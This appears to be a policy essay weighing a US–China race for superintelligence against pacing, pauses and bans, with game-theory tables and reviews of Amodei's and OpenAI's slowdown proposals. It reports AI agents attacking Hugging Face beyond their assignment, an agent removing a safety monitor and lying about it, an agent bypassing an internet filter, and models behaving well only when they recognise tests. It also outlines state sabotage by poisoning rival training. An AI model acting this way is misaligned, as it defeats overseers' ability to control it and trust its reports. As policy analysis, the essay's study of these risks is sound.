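Chinese companies are certainly building advanced AI. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited his plan as evidence that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

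But a company's roadmap is not a government programme, and Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This evidence covers only China's public actions, so it can't rule out a secret project, though one that needed tens of thousands of chips and a power station would be hard to hide.

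It's safe to assume that China will keep building better models, but much less clear that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Clayton also lists Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors, but none of them has produced a model close to the frontier. A country can be a serious hacking threat without being a contender to build superintelligence first.

### How far ahead the United States is

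The American lead looks tiny or enormous depending on what one measures.

The American lead looks tiny in tests of the models themselves. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to MeriTalk's report on Stanford University's annual AI Index. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the May 2023 gap at 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points.

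The two figures aren't quite comparable. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* attributes the 2.7% to Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena produces ratings like those of chess players, so the older figures in percentage points probably come from exam-style tests. Top models had Arena ratings of roughly 1,500 at the time. If Stanford took its percentage from those ratings, the gap was about 40 points, which would mean that voters preferred the American model about 56 times out of 100. Most people ask fairly ordinary questions, which two models can answer equally well even if only one of them could hack into a bank's computers.

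America's lead over China looks enormous when measured by investment. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). That comparison exaggerates the lead because it leaves out the Chinese state's investment funds, as CIW points out. It also measures only spending, and Chinese companies have evidently got a lot of performance for their money.

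Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. That lag was shorter partly because, although many leading open models are Chinese, Meta's Llama models were open and American. In June, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*), which is close to Epoch's average.

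A lag in months is the most useful measure for this argument because it can be compared directly with the length of a proposed delay. But it covers only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's cryptography discovery in November came from unreleased models, so the real gap may be wider than the gap between public models. China's laboratories may be holding models back too. All of these estimates also predate the American models that attacked Hugging Face in July.

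### What a lead is worth

A seven-month lead could be worth very little or almost everything. The difference depends mainly on whether AI starts to improve itself quickly.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a lead of months could grow to years. Suppose a company builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if research overall went only ten times faster than today, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A country that started this process seven months before its rival would have made almost six years of ordinary progress by the time the rival began.

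Such a lead might matter in war as well as in business. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that could find nuclear submarines, track mobile missile launchers or design an effective missile defence. A country with all three might no longer fear nuclear retaliation. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones devised by a superintelligence.

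If AI improves gradually, the advantage of being first is much smaller. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that military advantage is relative, so rivals who develop their own AI a few months later can keep up. It argues that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it produced a sudden leap and also defeated nuclear deterrence. Progress so far looks gradual, since neither country has turned a better model into a lasting lead. This is weak evidence about a future in which AI does the research, but it means supporters of a race are relying on a change that hasn't happened yet.

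### Whether China would keep going

Trump's argument that a slowdown helps Chinese firms is clearly right about a long halt by the United States alone. China has its own engineers, companies and power stations, and could keep developing AI during the halt. The argument is weaker against a short delay. If the United States is seven months ahead and stops for three, it is still four months ahead when it starts again, even if China doesn't slow down.

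If American companies produced less for a while, China might slow down a little, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. A follower learns from the leader by reading its research, using its products and sometimes stealing its secrets. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress depends on copying, so it would be unwise to count on a large effect.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China, too, may feel compelled to race if it believes that the United States is already doing so. American officials would then see their original fear confirmed.

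None of this shows what China would do if both countries agreed to slow down, the case most of the game theory below examines. According to Cybernews, Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, so the idea of such an agreement has hardly been tested.

### Whether the leader manages the risks better

The best evidence for this premise comes from computer security. When an American company's model finds a flaw in hospital software first, American hospitals can fix it before an attacker knows about it. The early-access scheme in Trump's June order depends on this. If a Chinese company had made the cryptography discovery in November, the NSA might have learned of it only after someone used it.

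It is harder to see how leadership protects anyone from an AI that its own developer can't control. The best answer is still the one Leopold Aschenbrenner gave in 2024, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the leader could "cash in" part of it and spend the time on safety. A country one year ahead could run a two-month safety test and keep its lead, while a country one month ahead would fall behind.

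A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up months of it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be under control. Sacks treats the lead as something the country could lose through regulation. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* likewise describes officials as wary of any step that would reduce it.

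Aschenbrenner also expected Washington to use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work, since China would have to stand by while the United States extended its lead, and then accept terms from a country that could overpower it.

### A model of the race

Incentives partly determine whether going faster adds more danger than leading removes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the standard model of these incentives.

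Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

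The model also includes enmity, the degree to which the teams dislike each other. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, and both know it. If both choose complete safety, A wins by 0.5 to 0.2. B can overtake by cutting its safety below 0.7, so A cuts its own safety to stay in front, and they keep cutting until B would gain nothing by taking more risk. A's safety then equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, A's safety is 0.3, and the world faces a 70% chance of disaster even though the more capable team won. If the enmity were 0.5, the chance would be 40%. With a lead of 1 or more, A could choose complete safety and still win.

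The paper's formulas also give the average risk before anyone knows which team will be strongest. The table shows the chance of disaster when capabilities vary at random between 0 and 2.

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

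More rivals and greater enmity generally make teams take more risks. This pattern matters more than the exact percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody can measure "capability" or "enmity" on such a scale.

Information about teams' capabilities also raises the risk, which is more surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. But extra teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

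The model supports one part of the primacy argument, that a leader far in front can afford to be careful. But the American lead is small, enmity is high, and each side can tell from public tests roughly how well the other is doing. American companies also race against one another, so there are more than two teams. The paper recommends merging teams where possible, which is one argument for a single government project of the kind Aschenbrenner wanted, whatever its other faults.

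The model leaves out joint safety research and the option to pause. Its finding about information is also hard to reconcile with any agreement to slow down, because each country would have to let the other see what it was doing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

### A payoff table with invented numbers

A simpler game between two countries does include the option of holding back. All its numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

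A country that wins the race safely gets 200 points, and one that comes second to a safe winner gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If anyone loses control of the AI, both countries lose 800 points. This risk is higher when both race, because a country hurries more against a rival than it would alone. If both hold back, they avoid the risk and get 120 points each from slower, shared progress.

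| | Low risk: 2% if one races, 3% if both do | Medium risk: 10% and 15% | High risk: 20% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 120 each | 120 each | 120 each |
| One races and the other holds back | 180 for the racer, −16 for the other | 100 for the racer, −80 for the other | 0 for the racer, −160 for the other |
| Both race | 73 each | −35 each | −170 each |

For example, a country that races alone at medium risk has a 90% chance of gaining 200 points and a 10% chance of losing 800, so its expected payoff is 180 minus 80, or 100 points.

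At low risk, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, racing brings 180 instead of 120, and if the rival races, it brings 73 instead of −16. Both therefore race and get 73 each, although they could have had 120 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Clayton's position makes good sense for a player in one.

At medium risk, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to hold back, it should hold back too, for a payoff of 120 instead of the 100 it would get by racing. If it expects the rival to race, racing is better, at −35 instead of −80. Restraint by both and a race by both are therefore each stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. At high risk, holding back is best whatever the rival does, because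 joining the race only makes a disaster more likely.

With these numbers, a country in the medium case should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 69% chance that its rival will too. If it scored second place at −600 points, as someone who feared living under Chinese domination might, it would need to be about 94% sure. Restraint by both would still be stable, but a vague promise from Beijing would not be enough to bring it about.

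Roussel and colleagues study a more detailed version, in which racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and one country may be ahead of the other. They find that a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller or when there is some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The temptation to race is strongest when the two countries are almost level. In one case, the leader pauses and the other country races to catch up, which is roughly what American officials fear.

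We can't tell from their model which of these cases we are in. The 15% is a rough figure drawn from surveys of researchers, and the result depends heavily on how bad a government thinks a loss of control would be. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Still, the paper concedes that there seems to be little room for a joint pause now.

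Clayton and his critics disagree partly about facts, namely how likely a loss of control is and whether either country could check on the other. Two people can agree on all the reasoning and still want opposite policies if one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 20%.

### Sabotage by rivals

The leading country also has to achieve dominance before its rivals stop it. This objection underlies Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues expect if any country bids for dominance.

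*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state might escalate its sabotage of a rival's AI project. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt the training data or the model, and the rival might not notice, since training runs often go wrong anyway. If that failed, the state could openly attack the cooling or power supply of the data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. Burying the data centres would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and a disloyal employee could still get in. To keep the sabotage from turning into a war, the paper recommends that governments make clear which actions would provoke which response, and that they build data centres far from cities.

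There are good reasons to doubt that China or the United States would go so far. Rendall and colleagues note that cyberattacks might not work, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the two countries already have a reason to fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

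The objection is strongest against an announced national project to reach superintelligence, which would give a rival an obvious target. It is weaker now, while several companies are gradually improving commercial products, because China would struggle to identify which training run was the dangerous one.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't argue for slowing down either. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would restrict and neither side could verify the other's compliance. They want the United States to compete hard in chips, drones and the use of AI, and to rely on the threat of sabotage to stop anyone from seeking a monopoly.

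### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Supporters of a race to superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman try to refute the case for a race using only these two assumptions, from which they derive three dangers.

The first danger is war. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to attack the project or steal from it. If China can steal the model, the United States loses its lead, but if good security prevents theft, an attack becomes more tempting. China might hold off if it believed it could still win, but a race that close would leave the United States no time to spare for safety.

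The next danger is loss of control, which would be worst with an AI that could defeat every army on Earth. Such an AI would also have to improve extremely fast to become decisive before rivals caught up, which would leave engineers very little time to check that their safeguards still worked.

Finally, whoever controlled such a system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which the authors think would make a coup far more likely. If the reason for beating China is to protect democracy, a victory that put this much power in a few hands could defeat that purpose.

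This is a strong argument against racing to superintelligence, but it does not apply to a more modest version of Clayton's position. He could just want American companies to stay some months ahead, sell more products and find software flaws first. Katzke and Futerman accept that keeping a general technological lead is a different policy from racing to superintelligence, but American officials seldom say what separates the two.

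A harder reply comes from an example in the paper itself. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it regards that outcome as no better than a loss of control. The risk of ruin is then 10% if it builds and 20% if it waits, so a government that cares only about its own survival will build.

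The answer changes if an agreement could reduce that 20% to below 10%. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that it could, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That was a reasonable guess in 2024 but looks doubtful now. The most capable models are commercial products, and an inspector might struggle to tell whether a data centre was serving customers or training the next model.

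### Faster development and faster adoption

"Winning" in AI can mean building more capable models or making better use of existing ones. Advocates of primacy usually treat these as one race, but a country can speed up either without the other. It can speed up development by doing bigger training runs and fewer tests before release, or speed up adoption by training nurses to use AI or letting a tax office buy it without two years of paperwork.

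For ordinary economic and military strength, adoption may well matter more than being at the technological frontier. Katzke and Futerman draw on research about electricity and other technologies with many uses, which suggests that a country can stay competitive without leading. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect successful adoption to be a determining factor in national strength. A country that runs seven-month-old models in every factory could easily gain more than one that has better models but uses them mostly to write emails.

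China seems to have understood this. Its "AI Plus" programme sets targets for use, and the country accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW. Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune (2026) that he considered China "the big winner in this tech war", partly because it uses AI more widely and has an advantage in generating power. He was explaining an investment decision, which isn't proof, but neither advantage depends on having the best model. The same article reports that Goldman Sachs expects an ageing power grid to hold AI back in the United States.

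The United States could therefore delay its most dangerous training runs and still compete hard with China in everything else. But money from customers pays for the next model, so faster adoption tends to speed up development. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a society can come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm. And if AI does begin to improve itself rapidly, a lead in development could matter more than any number of well-equipped factories.

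Clayton's comparison with aviation fits adoption better than development, because airlines needed passengers who trusted the aircraft.

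## The case for slowing the pace

People who want frontier AI to slow down disagree about how much, for how long, and who should decide.

### Four kinds of slowdown

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, without necessarily stopping it. A fixed pause stops a certain kind of training or deployment for a set time. A conditional pause stops it until somebody meets a requirement, such as writing safety rules, and a ban stops it with no planned end.

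Pacing has the most support inside the industry. AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted the phrase in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed all of Amodei's plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

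The best-known call for a fixed pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause with a set end date is easy to check, but it may end before anyone has solved the problem that prompted it.

The House version of Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would pause AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the models the bill covers, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Taken literally, this might stop a company from retraining a model to close a security hole. A government that liked the pause could also prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty. Common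 Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that Representative Ro Khanna announced a narrower plan in September to ban, at least temporarily, AI that improves itself without human input.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it. The two conditions make the prohibition a pause, though one that would be very hard to end.

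The Sanders–Casar ban is permanent. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it covers both AI that exceeds humans across most domains and any AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". A narrow system that excelled at designing viruses might therefore be illegal, although Bostrom wouldn't call it superintelligent. Offenders could face 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, so the dispute is not simply between the industry and outsiders.

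The day after the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause, regulation and a ban. She wanted them at the top of the Democrats' agenda "on day 1". She sits on a House subcommittee that deals with cybersecurity and technology but does not lead it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

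| Kind | What happens to frontier AI | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Development continues, with waits and outside checks | Amodei, Altman |
| Fixed pause | Some training stops until a date | The open letter of March 2023 |
| Conditional pause | Some training stops until rules or safeguards exist | Sanders, Casar, Ansari, Khanna |
| Ban | Nobody may build superintelligence | Sanders, Casar, Ansari; the October 2025 statement, with conditions for lifting it |

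Public opinion is closer to the critics of the race than to the White House. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But Trump told the UN General Assembly "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Wiblin counts at least 56 Democratic senators and 250 representatives, so overriding a veto would take up to 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Those votes would be hard to win for a bill that threatens engineers with prison.

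### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why he now wants to go slower. He believes AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face also persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned with its operators' wishes, could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a guess, but we should know by September 2027 whether he was right.

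He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describe them in more detail:

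1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as loss of control. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
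4. A company would wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The first two elements would close the largest gap in Trump's June order, which lets a company run a dangerous model on its own computers. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the rules, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger thezvi.

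The 60- to 90-day wait would slow a company's research less than its length suggests, because the company could keep working with the previous model and would lose only the extra speed of the new one. If the new model made research 20% faster, a 90-day wait would lose the company about 18 days of work. The wait would matter more if models began to design their own successors very quickly. A 90-day wait would then allow at most about four generations of models a year, a 60-day wait about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily about 26.

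Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic supports his criticism for ordinary progress. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to tell reliably how dangerous a model may become, so government approval could turn into "safety-washing". But Amodei's second element would let a regulator refuse permission even without a reliable test.

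Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. The first reason would not apply if every country paused together, and thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause in that case. His other two reasons suggest that he would not.

### AI that helps to build AI

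The argument for slowing down consists of four claims: AI increasingly speeds up AI research, safeguards are falling behind, companies would use extra time well, and companies and governments can coordinate and verify a slowdown. The first matters most for timing, because an accelerating problem leaves less time for a remedy than one that grows steadily.

The laboratories' own figures suggest that AI is rapidly taking on more of their work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though the company's own models made these ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined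 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security.

AI's share of a laboratory's work does not directly measure how much faster the laboratory becomes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% of the old time, making the laboratory about 1.35 times as fast. To double the laboratory's speed, AI would have to remove half of the work that holds everything else up. The true gain could be larger because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, the testing non-profit, that models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

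In a September paper, Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and other researchers set out the longer-term worry. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper reports tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that last months. The paper matters partly because senior people at two competing laboratories signed it. But extrapolating from short tasks to long ones assumes that no new obstacles arise, and long projects involve judgements about which questions are worth asking.

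The best contrary evidence comes from attempts to hand whole research projects to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The sample is small, and newer models have come out since. Demirer, Musolff and Yang likewise found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported in June that Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, thinks the companies are on a "hype train".

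OpenAI's account is also less dramatic than Amodei's. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in the company's base models in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, "and only in a smaller part to automation". Amodei had said that progress across the industry was speeding up mainly because of AI's own help. Both statements may be true, since Pachocki's covers only one stage of training at one company, but they don't establish how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

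Pachocki worries anyway because of what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when a somewhat better model began solving them one after another. He thinks research on training methods could see a similar rush of results as soon as 2027. The analogy is imperfect, as he partly concedes, because a new training method has to be tested on expensive chips, whereas a mathematician can check a proof at a desk.

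### Whether safeguards are falling behind

Pachocki expects AI to help with safety research too, but not fast enough to keep up if training accelerates as much as it could. He also expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models get better at recognising tests, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it.

One of those methods is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. This would have helped in July, when some of the agents wrote that their attack was outside the assignment, but nobody at OpenAI read this in time. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. Britain's AI Security Institute also doubted current safeguards in its November letter to Burnham.

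This claim seems better supported than the first, because the companies keep reporting failures that embarrass them. It is harder to know whether the gap is widening, because companies now search more thoroughly for such incidents than they did a year ago and would find more even if their models had not become worse. But whether the gap is growing hardly matters for a decision about pace if the present safeguards already fail and the next models will be more capable.

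### What companies did with extra time

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models a "gold mine" for such research and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The companies would spend the time on better-run operations, alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and testing, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

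OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown how they use a delay of a few weeks. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on models it meant to release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It also halted internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stronger controls, and began releasing the model on 3 September.

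On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. By early December, thezvi was reviewing the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

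Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities in the summer and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November it postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times reports that the company also paused releases and fixed 18,000 security issues.

The pauses are mixed evidence for Amodei's claim. The companies did stop work and gave something up to do so, and Anthropic's fixes probably made it harder to steal from. But OpenAI's agents got past a safeguard again 23 days after the company restarted its largest run, so two weeks were evidently not enough. The work we know about was also more on security and filters than on alignment or interpretability. Security fixes are easy to count, but no one can yet measure how much better a company understands its model. A year-long pause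 might produce more than security fixes, but none of these pauses lasted long enough to tell.

### How outsiders could check

A company that agrees to slow down needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators from groups like METR inside AI companies. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

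An evaluator at OpenAI in May might have asked what the agents' message board was before anyone wiped it. The investigators who came in August arrived after the damage and had only six days. But a company can ask an invited evaluator to leave, whereas bank supervisors work for an authority that can punish the bank. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, but thezvi finds that neither gives them the full access an employee has, since the companies have trade secrets to protect. This is understandable, but a company's most valuable secrets are its training methods, which an evaluator would need to see to judge whether the company was slowing down.

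Evaluators also need a limit to check against, and the simplest is one based on computing power. In June Anthropic proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Inspectors can count chips and check electricity bills, but as methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability. If the amount needed halved every year, after three years a company could reach that ability with an eighth of the computing and stay under the limit. Anthropic therefore wants to move to limits based on what models can do. These fit the danger better but depend on tests that models may learn to recognise.

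### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November Pachocki suggested a limit somewhere between the two. He wants companies to publish their base models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and to agree not to go below a certain score until they can monitor AI better.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If it gives three successive tokens in the text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average, 0.92, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to that power, or about 2.5. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

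OpenAI scores its models on its internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. The table converts the published scores into the typical probability a model gives the correct next token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
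| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The gain from 37% to 47% multiplies with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the recent model gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 did.

A company gets the measure's score before it has taught the model to do any particular job, so the score can serve as an early warning. The score also reflects improvements in method that a limit on computing would miss. But nobody can use it to identify a particular danger, and Pachocki himself does not know what abilities will appear at 0.7.

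Perplexity also misses most of what happens after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering its score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have stopped hardly any of the progress between them. If companies agreed to limit perplexity alone, they would have good reason to put more effort into the later stages of training. Pachocki refers to "perplexity and other measurements", and a limit would have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

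Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Mint's *Explained* notes that a comparison needs the same test text and the same way of cutting it into tokens. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder guesses, so its score per token looks worse. Engineers can correct for this by measuring surprise per character. Choosing the text is harder, because Anthropic cannot test its models on OpenAI's private code unless OpenAI shares it, and a company that knew the text could train on it. An independent body could keep a secret text and run the tests itself, a job that would suit embedded evaluators.

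The proposal sets no initial limit or date, and no other developer appears to have agreed to it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports doubts from Microsoft's AI chief and from researchers at Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers whose models anyone can download would accept a cap. Still, OpenAI gave its competitors information that companies usually guard closely, which is some evidence that the company is sincere.

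### A one-year slowdown in numbers

Clayton objects to slowing down because other countries would continue. How much this matters depends on how large the lead is and how sharp the slowdown is. The table uses Epoch AI's average estimate of the American lead, seven months, and both ends of its range. Suppose that the United States alone slows down for a year while China continues at its present speed, and that the two countries would otherwise advance equally fast.

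| American speed during the year | Starting lead of 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 8 months behind | 5 months behind | 2 months ahead |
| Half speed | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead | 8 months ahead |
| Three-quarters speed | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead | 11 months ahead |

Clayton is therefore right about a one-year halt by the United States alone, which would turn a typical seven-month lead into a five-month deficit. The country could instead slow to about 42% of its normal speed for a year and finish level. Slowing by 25% for the year would leave it four months ahead, though a government that believes a small lead could become decisive might not accept even that loss.

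The assumption that American and Chinese laboratories move at the same speed could be wrong in either direction. If American laboratories now move twice as fast because they have better AI assistance, they could halve their speed for a year and keep their whole seven-month lead. But Chinese laboratories should have similar assistance before the year is over.

A delay by a single company harms the country much less, though it is a serious setback for the company. While Anthropic waits six weeks to start pretraining, OpenAI and Google can carry on, so the American lead need not shrink at all.

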